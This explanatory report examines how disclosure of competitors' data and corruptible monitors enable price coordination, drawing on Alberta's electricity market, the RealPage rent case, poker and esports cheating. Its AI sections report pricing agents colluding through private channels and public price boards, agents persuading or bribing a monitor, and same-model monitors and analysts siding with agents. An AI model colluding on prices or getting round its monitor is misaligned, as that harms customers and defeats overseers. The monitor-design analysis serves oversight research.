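The Canadian province of Alberta released information far faster than Colombia. Until May 2017, its market operator published all offers to sell electricity about ten minutes after each hour ended, without the sellers' names. It released the names after 60 days. Five large firms controlled about two-thirds of the generating capacity, and they could change their prices until two hours before each hour began. So a firm could read the offers for 5 to 6 a.m. at 6:10 a.m. and use them to set its prices for the hour starting at 9 a.m.

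In 2013, Alberta's market monitor alleged that large firms were using this report to raise prices together. It claimed that they "tagged" their offers with particular patterns so that rivals could recognise them even without names.

*Electricity Market Data Transparency* (Baziliauskas, Sanderson and Yatchew, 2011), a report for the monitor, gives an example that shows why a firm might want its rivals to recognise it. Four plants can each supply 100 megawatts, at costs of $0, $10, $15 and $20, and customers need 200 megawatts. Each plant that sells receives the highest accepted price. If the others offer at cost, the $10 plant can raise the price alone, but only to $14.99, because the $15 plant would undercut anything higher. If the $15 plant agrees to ask for $20, the price can rise to $19.99. But the $15 plant then sells nothing in that hour, so it needs the others to do the same for it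 later. The scheme works better if each firm can tell which rival is holding its offer high and whether that rival is likely to keep doing so.

Brown, Eckert and Lin (2018), in *Information and Transparency in Wholesale Electricity Markets*, tested whether leaving out firms' names concealed who had made each offer. They found that one firm, TransCanada, chose the cents in its prices according to the date. On the first day of each month, its prices ended in 6 cents, or 6 cents plus a multiple of 9. The endings then rose by a set amount each day, and the pattern restarted every seven days. About 86.5% of TransCanada's offers above $100 fitted the pattern. A rival that attributed every matching offer to TransCanada would have been right 82% to 87% of the time.

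The timing is suspicious because the pattern began in May 2010, just after the monitor said that it would tolerate firms using their own market power, and ended in August 2013, when the monitor published its concerns about the report. However, TransCanada used the pattern at all hours, and its use did not vary noticeably with demand, so although the pattern identified the seller, it apparently did not signal when to raise prices.

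Another firm, Capital Power, used its pattern more selectively. In about 10% of hours, it submitted a series of at least four offers exactly $1 apart. In peak hours with this pattern, it offered about 55% of its electricity at $800 or more, compared with less than 25% in other peak hours. But offers from ATCO, a large rival, often looked similar, so other large firms using the pattern to identify Capital Power's offers would have been right only about a third of the time. ATCO, which could rule out its own offers, would have been right 80% of the time.

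Firms could reveal their identity through their offers without intending to. ATCO made 89% of the high-priced offers for exactly 46 megawatt-hours, perhaps because of the size of its equipment. The names released after 60 days also let rivals check their earlier guesses. An AI agent could train on the old named offers to learn each seller's habits, then use them to identify the sellers behind today's anonymous offers. A marketplace that releases anonymous records quickly and names later should therefore assume that its agents can identify one another.

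Firms can also send a lot of information through deliberate signals. The cents in a price can take 100 values, so each offer can carry up to 6.6 bits, and a firm could make seven offers per plant every hour. Changing the cents costs the firm almost nothing because it rarely affects which plants sell.

### Whether Alberta's firms colluded

Brown and colleagues then looked at how firms reacted to the published offers after four hours, the soonest a firm could use the report. When rivals suddenly moved at least 100 megawatt-hours above $100, the chance that ATCO made a similar, smaller move rose by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of about 12%. For Capital Power, it rose by 2.2 points, from about 6%. TransCanada did not react this way. Capital Power reacted most strongly to ATCO, which suggests that it could recognise ATCO's offers.

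The evidence that firms acted on deliberate tags is weaker. Another version of the paper's abstract, listed by Future Energy Systems, reports only "limited evidence" that firms responded differently when one large firm used its pattern. Firms seem to have used the report and known something about who made the offers, but that doesn't show they agreed to raise prices.

Olmstead, Ayres and Lomas, in *Offer Price Information and the Exercise of Market Power*, estimated what the report cost customers. Using confidential data on when each firm changed its offers, they recalculated the market price for every hour from 2010 to 2015 without the price changes that firms made after the last report those firms could use. The changes had raised the price by an average of $2.48 per megawatt-hour, or about 4.2%, which added about $1.14 billion to the value of the electricity consumed over the six years.

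One of their examples, from September 6, 2011, shows how this could happen. The report published soon after 6 a.m. showed that nobody had offered electricity at any price between $620 and $955.65. Within the next 50 minutes, firms moved 542 megawatts of offers for later hours to prices between about $921 and $955, just below the top of the gap. The price for the hour starting at 9 a.m. was $848.80, compared with about $295 if firms had not changed their offers.

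This was an extreme hour. Late changes lowered the price in 23% of hours and raised it in 14%, but the increases were much larger than the decreases. The method assumes that nothing else firms learned in that last hour systematically affected their offers. It also ignores the influence of earlier reports, so the true effect could be higher or lower. Brown and colleagues object to similar calculations because firms might have made different offers from the start if they had known they could not revise them.

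Olmstead and colleagues, two of whom worked for the market monitor, interpret the increase as firms using their own market power more effectively, not as collusion. That is plausible for the September example, because a firm that sees a gap in its rivals' prices can decide alone to raise its own price. In 2017, Alberta's utilities regulator similarly found that the report had helped firms raise prices and that they could have used it for signalling, but it did not find that they had coordinated in any specific case. It ordered the operator to stop publishing the report.

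If a monitor leaks AI agents' plans to their rivals, prices can rise even when the agents have no agreement. A monitor that tests only for collusion could therefore miss harm caused by its own leaks.

### Release rules and evidence elsewhere

Alberta was unusual. Baziliauskas and colleagues described the rules in several other electricity markets as of 2011. The table's figures for Colombia come from Bernasconi and colleagues.

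| Market | What competitors could see | When |
|---|---|---|
| Alberta, until 2017 | Every offer, without names | About 10 minutes after the hour |
| Alberta | Every offer, with names | 60 days |
| Australia | Offers with identities | 1 day |
| Colombia, until February 2009 | Bids and production schedules | 2 days |
| New Zealand | Offers with identities | 2 weeks |
| Texas | Totals for each zone | 2 weeks |
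| Five other US markets, including California and New York | Offers | At least 90 days |
| Colombia, from February 2009 | Bids and production schedules | 90 days |

Elsewhere in their report, Baziliauskas and colleagues put the minimum delay for federally regulated US markets at 30 days. Some markets still hide sellers' identities after a long delay, which makes it harder for firms to match a rival's habits to its name. Comparing the markets can't show which rule works best, because they also differ in how many sellers they have and how they pay them.

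Changes within a single market are more informative, and most of those that Bernasconi and colleagues cite suggest that disclosure helped sellers. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard found that ready-mixed concrete prices rose in Denmark after the antitrust authority published individual firms' prices. Luco found that disclosure raised profit margins at petrol stations in Chile. Byrne and de Roos studied a rule that made petrol stations commit to their prices a day ahead and post them on a government website, so that stations could monitor one another and coordinate.

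Another petrol study on their list, by Byrne and colleagues, fits less well. When one firm lost access to frequent data about its rivals' prices, competition weakened. Removing information from only one seller is different from delaying it for everyone, and may leave that seller less able to respond to price cuts. An operator that finds one agent reading the monitor's records should therefore block access for all agents.

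US officials have considered the same trade-off. According to Brown and colleagues, the federal energy regulator began considering more disclosure in natural gas markets in 2012. The Department of Justice warned that this could help firms coordinate, and the regulator dropped the idea in 2015. The European Commission, however, required more disclosure from electricity markets in 2013, including plant outages and the output of individual plants.

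### The case for early disclosure

Market information also has honest uses. When the monitor consulted Alberta's market participants, all who responded wanted to keep at least the existing level of disclosure. Some large industrial customers used the hourly offers to predict expensive periods and cut their consumption during them, which makes it harder for sellers to raise prices. Many participants said that smaller firms would be at a disadvantage without this disclosure, because a large generator always knows about its own outages, while a small one would have to wait or pay for the information. Better information can also make the market less risky for new entrants.

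Economic theory supports part of this argument. Brown and colleagues describe a model by Holmberg and Wolak in which two sellers compete once without knowing each other's costs, and their markups are lower when their information is more similar. But Holmberg and Wolak accept that disclosure could help sellers collude when they compete repeatedly, as generators do every hour.

The unanimous response is weak evidence about the public interest, since firms that might gain from higher prices have their own reasons to defend the report. The concern about smaller firms is more convincing. On a marketplace for AI agents, a delay would hurt small sellers more, because a seller with a hundred agents could combine what they observe, while a seller with one agent would depend on public data.

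Baziliauskas and colleagues looked for ways to keep the benefits while making coordination harder. One was to publish offers in bands, so an offer of $726.23 would appear as $720 to $730. That would hide TransCanada's cents and Capital Power's $1 steps, but not ATCO's unusual quantities. Another was to publish the outages customers want to know about without showing every plant's output. They also pointed to Australia, where sellers can move electricity between the prices they have set for the day but can't change those prices, so a firm that uses its price to send a signal must keep that price for the rest of the day.

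They also warned that firms might find other ways to signal once disclosure was delayed, so the authorities would need to punish private sharing as well. The problem can also persist in related markets. The consultancy CRA (2023) reviewed Alberta's separate market for reserve power and still listed visible offers among the features that make coordination easier, although it did not test whether firms were coordinating.

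### AI sellers with a public price board

AI agents can coordinate on prices with very little help. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a pricing game with between three and eight agents. Each agent paid the same wholesale price and aimed to maximise its own profit. In one version, the agents could talk through a private channel, and they began to collude almost immediately. One agent argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin," and by the third round the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

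Anthropic then removed all direct communication channels. The agents could still see a public board of everyone's prices, and they used it to match one another's prices to the penny. Anthropic describes this as collusion too.

The second result, the matching prices, is much weaker evidence of collusion than the explicit agreements in the private channel. In this type of game, sellers with identical costs would also charge almost identical prices if they competed fiercely, because each would undercut the others until there was hardly any profit left. Matching prices are a sign of collusion only if they stay well above cost. Anthropic gives neither the price levels nor the number of runs, so readers can't tell how much customers overpaid or how often the agents coordinated.

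The agents' similarity may also have contributed. Anthropic found that agents built on the same model often make the same choice in the same situation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, its agents all adopted the same strategy and then all defected at once, which lowered their rewards. Similar agents may therefore easily settle on a common price, but they may also abandon it together, with or without a disclosure delay.

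Anthropic's experiment did not vary how long the agents had to wait to see one another's prices. Running the same game with the board showing prices immediately, after ten rounds, or after fifty rounds would test whether a delay weakens coordination between AI sellers. But many marketplaces could not use such a delay even if it worked, because their shoppers, unlike Colombia's electricity customers, need to see each seller's price before they buy.

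## When the party that sees everything advises or sides with the agents

Delays and barriers keep sellers from seeing one another's data, but sellers can coordinate prices without seeing it if someone who has all of it tells each of them what to charge. A monitor that also gave pricing advice could do this. Even if a monitor gives no advice, an agent might bribe it or persuade it to take the agent's side.

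### How private advice coordinates rivals

Suppose sellers A and B each choose a high or low price every day. The first number in each cell is A's profit and the second is B's.

| | B high | B low |
|---|---|---|
| A high | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| A low | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

A seller's best reply to a high price is a low one, but if both charge low prices, neither makes a profit. If the sellers choose independently, they can settle into each charging the high price two-thirds of the time. They then earn an average of about 4.67 a day, and on one day in nine they both charge the low price and earn nothing.

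A mediator can raise the sellers' profits. Each day it picks at random one of the three cells with at least one high price, and privately tells each seller only their own price. If A hears "low", it knows that B heard "high", so A earns 7 by obeying and would earn 6 by going high. If A hears "high", B is equally likely to have heard either price. A then expects (6 + 2)/2 = 4 from obeying and (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 from going low. Neither seller gains by disobeying, so the price wars stop and the average profit rises to 5.

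Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium. Let p(a, b) be the probability that the mediator recommends price a to A and price b to B, and let u be A's profit. For every price a that the mediator might recommend to A, and every alternative a′, the condition is

Σ_b p(a, b) · [u(a, b) − u(a′, b)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over B's possible recommendations. The same must hold for B.

The scheme works only because the recommendations are private. If the mediator published both, then on days when both were "high", each seller would switch to "low" to earn 7. A's recommendation reveals a little about B's (about 0.25 bits a day), but the mediator chooses both by a random draw and uses none of the sellers' private data.

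A mediator that also collects private information can sustain much more collusion. In *Collusion through mediated communication in repeated games with imperfect private monitoring* (Aoyagi, 2005), players meet repeatedly and see each other's conduct only through unreliable private signals. The mediator gathers their information and gives each player an instruction they are free to ignore. Aoyagi proves that if the other players' combined signals almost perfectly reveal what any one player did, sufficiently patient players can sustain essentially any outcome that all of them prefer to ordinary competition.

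A mediator can make disclosure delays ineffective. Suppose three sellers quote prices privately and A undercuts the others. B and C may each lose a few customers and put it down to chance, but a mediator that hears from both can work out what happened and tell them when to retaliate. Publishing prices 90 days late wouldn't slow this down, because the mediator gets its reports directly. *Perfect Versus Imperfect Monitoring in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2013) shows that even with a mediator, players can sometimes do better when they see one another's actions less clearly.

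Privacy guarantees don't solve the problem either. A mediator that tells every seller to charge 20% more, regardless of their data, reveals nothing about that data and so satisfies joint differential privacy perfectly.

### The RealPage case

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes how two RealPage products used confidential data from competing landlords, such as rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. The software gave each landlord a recommended rent calculated partly from its rivals' records.

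The department sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six landlords to the case in January 2025. It alleged that the landlords had agreed both to share data and to use software that aligned their prices. For example, the software calculated a price floor and ceiling from competitors' data. It would not recommend a rent below the floor, but it could recommend one above the ceiling. The department also alleged that competing landlords shared information outside the software, by discussing pricing strategies and confidential market trends at RealPage's user meetings.

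Whether the software raised rents is in dispute. ProPublica reports that, according to prosecutors, one landlord began increasing rents within a week of adopting it and had raised them by more than 25% within 11 months. That figure covers only one landlord and doesn't show how much rents would have risen anyway. RealPage denies any wrongdoing. One of its lawyers argued that its pooled data included the rents tenants actually paid, which are typically lower than advertised rents, and that using this data led to lower rents and fewer vacancies. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a critic of the company, cites research by Calder-Wang and Kim that links widespread algorithmic pricing to faster falls in rents when predicted demand is low. But software could respond quickly to weak demand and still keep rents too high on average.

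In November 2025, RealPage and the department proposed a settlement with these main terms:

- When the software recommends a rent, it may use only the landlord's own confidential data and public data, with narrow exceptions.
- RealPage may train its models on competitors' confidential data only if the data is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from an active lease.
- The three existing models may not use geographic detail finer than a state, and new models trained on confidential data may not use any detail below the national level.
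- RealPage may not require or reward landlords for accepting its recommendations.
- A monitor chosen by the department will check compliance for three years, at RealPage's expense. The department can extend this by up to 18 months and can inspect the software's code.

One exception lets a building with less than two years of history borrow data from another owner's building, but only if its own owner has nothing comparable and the other building is in a different metropolitan area. RealPage may not lend the same data to two competing owners in one area, because the shared input would push their rents in the same direction.

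The department received eight public comments and still considered the settlement adequate. A federal judge approved it in May 2026 (Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage paid the department no penalty and admitted no wrongdoing. An earlier criminal investigation had ended without action, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. North Carolina's own case was still active when the judge approved the federal settlement, WSOC-TV reported. A Tennessee court has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in a separate class action by renters (Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The defendants who settled that case also deny wrongdoing, and no court has decided whether the software fixed prices.

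### Why live data and training data got different rules

Paul, Weiss illustrates the ban on live data with three nearby buildings. The software is not allowed to use confidential occupancy figures from buildings B and C to adjust its recommendation for building A. If B has 30 empty flats, its owner will probably have to cut rents soon, and A's owner would profit from knowing that today. A year later, that figure is nearly useless for predicting what B's owner will do next.

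Training turns many such records into general patterns, like how likely tenants are to renew after a given offer. The age limit is meant to keep current information about particular buildings out of these patterns. The department chose 12 months because that is the most common lease length, and only about 7% of leases run longer. It treats any lease record more than 16 months old as inactive. The geographic limit has a similar purpose. States tend to be larger than the biggest local market in the case, so a model that can't distinguish areas within a state shouldn't learn the habits of landlords in one city.

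Like any delay, the age limit protects short-lived facts better than lasting habits. It also doesn't stop a model from giving every landlord the same kind of advice. The American Antitrust Institute objects that RealPage could recommend an arbitrary 20% increase to everyone in a market without using any confidential data. Landlords who expected their rivals to get similar advice could then safely raise rents by 10%.

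That example leaves out a step. Suppose a landlord whose rivals have raised rents by 10% does best by going up only 5%. Once everyone has gone up 10%, each landlord would prefer to come down to 5%, then to 2.5%, and rents would drift back. Rents would stay up only if landlords feared retaliation or habitually accepted the recommendations. The settlement's rules on acceptance therefore matter more than they seem to. Landlords must now set their own limits for accepting recommendations automatically, and the software must let rents fall below the floor by the same percentage as it lets them rise above the ceiling. The institute replies that a recommendation can influence even a landlord who rejects it, so the gap between the recommended rent and the final one would be a better measure.

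The institute also points out that a landlord may collect its competitors' data itself and type it into the software, which can then use that data in its recommendations to that landlord. In a city with a few large landlords, this could return much of the banned information to the software.

Other rules go further than the RealPage settlement. The U.S. Department of Justice's September *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) describes a proposed settlement that would bar the landlord Pinnacle from using any outside pricing algorithm trained on other landlords' data, however old. New York has banned rent-setting software that draws on data from several unaffiliated landlords, even if the data is public, according to *DOJ’s RealPage Settlement* by Albertson, Ensign and colleagues. RealPage has challenged the law as a violation of free speech. New York's law comes closest to treating common advice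 as the problem, but it might not cover a blanket 20% recommendation, which would use no landlord's data.

### Leaks by brokers

Financial firms have relied on Chinese walls between departments for decades, but these do little when the same people, such as stockbrokers, serve clients with opposing interests. A broker who handles a fund's forced sale of shares knows that the price is likely to fall and then recover. Another client with this knowledge could sell alongside the fund and buy the shares back more cheaply.

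In *Brokers and Order Flow Leakage* (2019), Barbon, Di Maggio and colleagues looked for signs of this in records of individual trades. They identified large liquidations that temporarily pushed prices down, found the brokers who had handled them, and examined how those brokers' other clients traded. These clients were more likely to trade against the distressed fund than to buy the shares it was selling. The clients made about 0.25% over ten days, and the fund's cost of selling rose by 40%.

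The study's evidence of leaks comes from trading patterns, which can't show what a broker told anyone. But the result is what we would expect if brokers do favours for clients who bring them business. A broker could do such a favour without sharing any records, just by saying "I'd wait a few days before buying." A monitor with paying customers among the agents it watches would face the same temptation, and a log of the files it shared would not reveal a hint like this.

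RealPage employed advisers in a similar role, who helped landlords set up the software and manage their rents. The settlement prohibits them from disclosing other owners' confidential data, and they must confirm every year, under penalty of perjury, that they haven't. That threat might deter an adviser from quoting a rival's figures, but it would be hard to enforce against vague advice.

### Bribing the monitor

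The standard economic model of a corrupt monitor comes from *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), a working paper published the following year. The model has three parties: a principal who sets the rules, an agent with private information, and a supervisor who knows more about the agent than the principal does. The agent can pay the supervisor to hide evidence, but the supervisor can't forge it.

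Suppose a marketplace lets seller A charge 6 more when its stock is expensive. A's stock is cheap, and the monitor has found the invoice that proves it. If A would lose 6 when the monitor reports the invoice, A will pay the monitor up to 6 to hide it. The marketplace can prevent this by paying the monitor slightly more than 6 for every such invoice it reports, but that uses up everything customers would have saved.

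The marketplace could recover some of the cost by lowering the monitor's basic pay, but the monitor's income would then be uncertain. It could also reduce the extra amount that sellers with expensive stock may charge, say from 6 to 4, to make lying less profitable. Honest sellers whose stock is expensive would then lose money or stop selling. Tirole's general conclusion is that a supervisor is still worth having but collusion makes supervision less efficient, according to von Negenborn and Pollrich's summary in *Sweet Lemons* (2018).

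An agent might also bribe the monitor not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) treats this separately from an agreement to misreport what the monitor found. With AI agents, the operator can test for it by planting fake cases of collusion among the real cases. If a monitor skips 10% of its cases at random, there is a 99.5% chance that it will skip at least one of 50 planted cases and be exposed. But a monitor that has agreed to ignore only A would pass unless the planted cases appear to come from A.

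### Keeping the monitor's incentives secret

An agent that knows the monitor's wage knows exactly how large a bribe to offer. Ortner and Chassang (2018) propose varying the wage at random and telling only the monitor what it is.

Suppose A would earn 60 by breaking a rule and faces a fine of 100 if the monitor reports it. The operator eventually discovers every bribe, too late to fine A but in time to withhold the monitor's wage for that job. If A knows the wage is 50, it can offer the monitor slightly more than 50 and keep nearly 10. The operator has to pay a wage of 60 to make cheating unprofitable.

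Suppose the operator pays 60 for a random 60% of jobs and nothing for the rest. A tiny bribe works only when the wage is zero. With a tiny bribe, A gains 60 from breaking the rule but faces a 60% chance of a fine of 100, so its expected gain is zero. A bribe of slightly more than 60 always works but costs more than A gains. A bribe in between works no more often than the tiny one and costs more. This makes bribery unprofitable with an average wage of 36 instead of 60.

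Von Negenborn and Pollrich go further by also randomising what the agent receives. In their example, a company wants to build a branch at whichever of two sites suits it better. A manager and a supervisor both know which site that is, but the manager would gain 10 from the wrong choice. With known payments, no scheme works, because it would have to meet two contradictory conditions. If the north site is better, an honest report has to earn the pair at least 10 more in total than a false one, so "north" must pay at least 10 more than "south". If the south site is better, "south" must pay at least 10 more than "north".

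A later version of the paper solves the problem with two payment schedules. The company picks one by a fair coin flip and tells only the supervisor which one it picked. If the right site is north, the payments are as follows, and the two pay a large penalty if their reports disagree.

| Joint report | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| North (true) | Manager +11, supervisor −5.5 | Manager −11, supervisor +5.5 |
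| South (false) | Manager −11, supervisor +5.5 | Manager +11, supervisor −5.5 |

Under schedule 1, the supervisor gains 11 from a joint lie and the manager loses a net 12, after counting the 10 gained from the preferred site. Under schedule 2, the supervisor loses 11 and the manager gains 32. The manager would want to collude under schedule 2 but doesn't know which schedule applies.

If the manager offers a bribe of less than 11, only a supervisor on schedule 1 accepts, and the manager loses 12 plus the bribe. Even if a schedule 1 supervisor took no bribe and paid the manager for lying, it would pay at most 11, which doesn't cover the 12. If the manager offers more than 11, the supervisor always accepts, but the manager's average gain from lying is (32 − 12)/2 = 10, which is less than the bribe. So no bribe is worth offering. When both report honestly, each receives zero on average, so the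 company pays nothing on average for honest reports.

The economist George Akerlof described the same problem in the used car market, where buyers can't tell good cars from bad and may refuse to buy at all. Von Negenborn and Pollrich prove that the method works for any number of possible facts, as long as the company could achieve the same result if the supervisor's information were public.

The theorem assumes that people care only about average payoffs, and that they settle the bribe before the payments arrive and can't make it depend on those payments. The scheme would fail if the manager could promise "I'll pay you 15 if I turn out to be on schedule 2", or if the supervisor could prove which schedule applied. The paper argues that such uncertainty already exists in ordinary audits, where a manager may not know whether an audit is random or a response to suspicious figures.

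### When one AI monitor serves many agents

Money might not sway an AI monitor, but other things could. The company that runs it might earn fees from the sellers, or training might have rewarded the monitor for being helpful to whoever is talking to it. An agent could also argue to the monitor that its conduct was harmless. The operator can reduce the risk from fees by choosing the monitor and making sure the monitor's fees don't depend on the sellers' profits. RealPage pays for its compliance monitor, but the Justice Department alone picks the monitor and must approve the terms.

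Secret incentives are harder to use when the monitor and the agents are copies of one model. Von Negenborn and Pollrich's scheme relies on the manager being unable to trust what the supervisor says about the schedule, because a supervisor on schedule 1 would claim to be on schedule 2. If the manager and supervisor were copies of a model that are honest with one another, the supervisor would reveal the schedule truthfully, and whenever it was schedule 2, the pair could lie and share a joint gain of 21. Agent A could also test arguments on its own copy of the model until one persuaded it, then try that argument on the monitor. Even with the copy, A could not guess a random number supplied only to the monitor, but it could ask the monitor for it.

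The evidence on how far copies favour one another is mixed. In the experiment by Nakamura and colleagues, a monitor running the same model as the agents reported their plans, and the coalition's advantage almost disappeared. But METR's AI analysts tended to side with the agents they were studying, some of which ran on the same model as the analysts. Nakamura's monitor had a narrow instruction to report coalition planning, while METR's analysts had to judge how bad the conduct was. A shared model is probably less dangerous when the monitor's task gives it little room to favour the agents.

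Adding a second monitor helps only if it fails for different reasons than the first. If A has a 10% chance of persuading each of two independent monitors, it has a 1% chance of persuading both. If they run the same model, an argument that works on one will usually work on the other, and the chance of persuading both stays close to 10%. The second monitor should run a different developer's model, and the agents shouldn't be able to send it messages.

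The simplest safeguard is to forbid the monitor from giving pricing advice. If one provider does advise many competing sellers, the marketplace can test the advice in two ways. It can run a noninterference test, changing seller B's confidential data to see whether the recommendation to seller A changes. It can also keep all the data the same and tell the software that A is its only client. A's most profitable price depends on what its rivals charge, not on who advises them, so if the recommended price drops when the rivals stop being clients, the software has been taking their profits into account. A rule that recommends high prices to everyone would pass both tests, so the marketplace also needs to compare the recommendation with the price that would maximize A's own profit.

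## Cheating through spectator and monitoring views in games

Poker, bridge and some video games depend on players not seeing one another's cards or positions. Someone else usually has to see them to run the game, check it or show it to an audience, and a player who gets access to that view has a large advantage. In several cases, other people noticed the cheating because the cheater played better than anyone could with only their own information.

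### Insider accounts at two poker sites

An online poker site's server has to store every player's hole cards, which only that player should see. In 2007, insiders at Absolute Poker used software that let them see opponents' hole cards, according to Computerworld's *Online poker cheating demonstrates insider risk*.

A call in a September tournament exposed the cheating. The professional Marco Johnson bluffed with all his chips, holding nothing better than a nine, and an account named Potripper called with only a ten, the magazine Card Player reported. The call would have lost to almost anything else Johnson might have held, including most other bluffs. When Johnson asked for the usual record of the hands, the site sent him a file containing everyone's hole cards and a list of who had watched each table, Schneier writes in *Cheating in Online Poker*. The file appeared to show that someone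 at an Absolute Poker internet address had observed Potripper's game, according to The Register's *Absolute Poker probed for insider cheating* (2007).

The Kahnawake Gaming Commission, the site's regulator in Canada, found that the cheating had lasted about six weeks and that the company had deleted game logs and failed to report the breach within 24 hours. The commission fined the company $500,000 and ordered two years of random audits, according to Card Player's *Absolute Poker Fined $500,000 for Security Breach*. But it declined to name the cheat or give the name to prosecutors, according to HeraldNet's *Cheating plagues online gambling sites*.

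The cheating at UltimateBet went on much longer, from June 2003 to December 2007. The commission traced it to 23 accounts with 117 usernames, according to Card Player's *Kahnawake Issues Final Report on Online Poker Scandal*. Players got back more than $22 million. The commission fined the site $1.5 million, though an outside investigator had recommended suspending or closing it.

In a 2008 statement reproduced by the Poker Players Alliance (2008), the commission said it had "clear and convincing evidence" that Russell Hamilton, who was associated with the site's affiliate program, was the main person responsible. Gaming Intelligence reported that the commission said judging criminal guilt was outside its mandate and gave law enforcement information about 31 people linked to Hamilton and the accounts.

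### Bridge players who watched their own tables

Bridge is a card game for two pairs, in which players can't see most of the other hands. Bridge Base Online, which many clubs moved to during the 2020 pandemic, let spectators see all four hands. Some players used a second account to watch their own table. Bridge players call this self-kibitzing, because a kibitzer is a spectator.

The English Bridge Union gave one player a two-year ban for doing this between March and June 2020, according to its announcement, quoted in the forum thread *BBO,ACBL, and the C word* (2020). That July, the Polish player Michał Nowosadzki published a confession, writing that nobody else had known and that the evidence the site showed him made the cheating obvious (quoted in MacLean, *Card Confessions*, 2021). The Neapolitan Club reported that the Polish federation called his behaviour reprehensible but decided not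 to open disciplinary proceedings.

It is unclear how common this was. A column in The Spectator's *Bridge* (2020) described it as rife, from club players to world champions, but that is one writer's impression. According to Gross, investigators had to go through hundreds of hands to build a case against a player. The cheats often had little to gain. The SBU, Scotland's bridge federation, noted that most online matches offered neither money nor ranking points. It also said that a very small minority of players saw nothing wrong with watching their own matches.

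NZ Bridge added a rule against logging in under more than one account during play, but it is hard to enforce against someone who borrows a friend's account. The American league banned spectators from a major online event and required a video camera on each player, according to the Neapolitan Club. Most top online events have since made self-kibitzing impossible, so investigators now worry more about partners who secretly exchange information. Some pairs were already phoning or texting each other in 2020, which removing the spectator view does not prevent.

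### Coaches with a free camera

In Counter-Strike: Global Offensive, a team shooting game, knowing where the opponents are is a big advantage. Coaches could follow the match to help their own team. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Gaming and esports download* (2020), a software fault let some coaches watch from anywhere on the map without anyone noticing, and they passed on what they saw.

Michal Slowinski and Steve Dudenhoeffer made the bug public in 2020 and identified three coaches who had used it (Schlosser Vila, 2020, *37 And Counting*). The Esports Integrity Commission then hired Slowinski to help with its inquiry (Commission statement in Mallow, *ESIC Issues Sanctions Against Almost 40 CS:GO Coaches Over Spectator Bug Exploitation*). The investigators had match recordings going back to 2016, so they could look for abuse that nobody had suspected at the time.

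In September 2020, the commission banned 37 people, mainly coaches, for 3.75 to 36 months. Coaches who had confessed before the investigation began had their bans cut by 40%, according to Inven Global's *37 CSGO coaches have been banned by ESIC*. Valve, the game's developer, reported that it had fixed the fault.

The investigators found abuse in 96 matches, but accounts differ on how many they had checked. The tournament organiser ESL's *Exploitation of coach spectating bug in CS:GO* (2020) gives 99,695 recordings analysed so far, which would be a rate of about 0.1%. According to Upcomer's *ESIC uncovered 96 instances of CSGO bug exploited in investigation*, they had reviewed only 20% of 99,650, which would be about 0.5%. The first round missed some cases, since RTP Arena was still reporting new bans in March 2022. According to Dot Esports, the commission also could not establish whether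 the players knew where their coach's information came from.

### The camera inside the card shuffler

The DeckMate 2 is a machine that shuffles cards in casinos and some private games. Its internal camera checks that the deck is complete, which is meant to prevent cheating. In 2023, researchers at the security firm IOActive showed that someone with physical access to the machine could use the camera to send the order of the cards to a phone during a game, as the journalist Andy Greenberg explains in KBIA's *FBI says card shuffling machines were hacked* (2025).

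In October 2025, US prosecutors charged 31 people with rigging illegal poker games in this and other ways. The *Indictment* (2025), filed in the U.S. District Court, Eastern District of New York, alleges that altered machines read the deck and predicted which player would have the best hand, and that an operator elsewhere received the prediction and phoned it to a cheat at the table called the "Quarterback", who signalled to the others. The signals were usually gestures such as touching certain chips, according to *31 Defendants, Including Members and Associates of Organized Crime Families* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York). Greenberg points out that a player who has folded can pick up a phone without looking suspicious.

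Prosecutors say the victims have lost at least $7.15 million since April 2019, including about $1.8 million lost by one person. They also allege that some of the defendants robbed a supplier at gunpoint to get a particular model of rigged shuffler.

Guilty pleas have since confirmed part of this. The former basketball player Damon Jones admitted in April 2026 to luring victims to rigged games and playing on cheating teams, according to the same prosecutors' announcement, *Former National Basketball Association Player and Coach Damon Jones Pleads Guilty*. Shane Hennen, whom prosecutors accuse of supplying cheating technology, pleaded guilty to fraud conspiracy in August, according to Front Office Sports' *Central Figure in Basketball Betting Cases Pleads Guilty to Poker Fraud* (2026). The best-known defendant, the basketball coach Chauncey Billups, denies wrongdoing. His trial is due in March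 2027, according to Law360's *Ex-NBA Coach's Rigged Poker Game Trial Pushed To 2027*.

The manufacturer has updated the software and disabled the port that attackers could use to alter it, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-34500* (2025). That should help casinos, where other people watch the machine, but it offers much less protection in a private game whose host owns the shuffler and wants to cheat. A marketplace has the same problem if the company that runs its monitor is working with one of the sellers.

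### How long a broadcast delay needs to be

Organisers of televised games often delay the broadcast so that nobody can use it to help a player. The right delay depends on how long the information stays useful, and practice varies.

| Game | Usual delay | What a viewer could pass on | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | About 30 minutes, sometimes longer | Opponents' hole cards | Until the hand ends, usually a few minutes |
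| Chess | About 15 minutes, at events that use a delay | A computer's suggested move | Until the player moves |
| Counter-Strike | From a minute or two to several minutes | Opponents' positions | Seconds, or at most the rest of the round |

A 30-minute broadcast delay is long enough to protect the cards in a poker hand. But the broadcast also reveals who bluffed, and an opponent who hears about it half an hour later can use that information for the rest of the day. To keep a player's habits hidden too, the organiser would have to withhold the hole cards until the tournament ends.

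Chess players can already see the whole board, so the broadcast delay is meant to stop an accomplice from running the position through a computer and signalling the answer. Fifteen minutes is too short to rule this out, because a player with two hours for the first 40 moves has enough time to wait 15 minutes for help on each of two or three critical moves.

In most bridge tournaments, different tables play the same deals so that organisers can compare the results. Seeing a deal that has finished at one table can therefore still help a player who has yet to reach it. The spectator view has to be delayed until the last table has played the deal.

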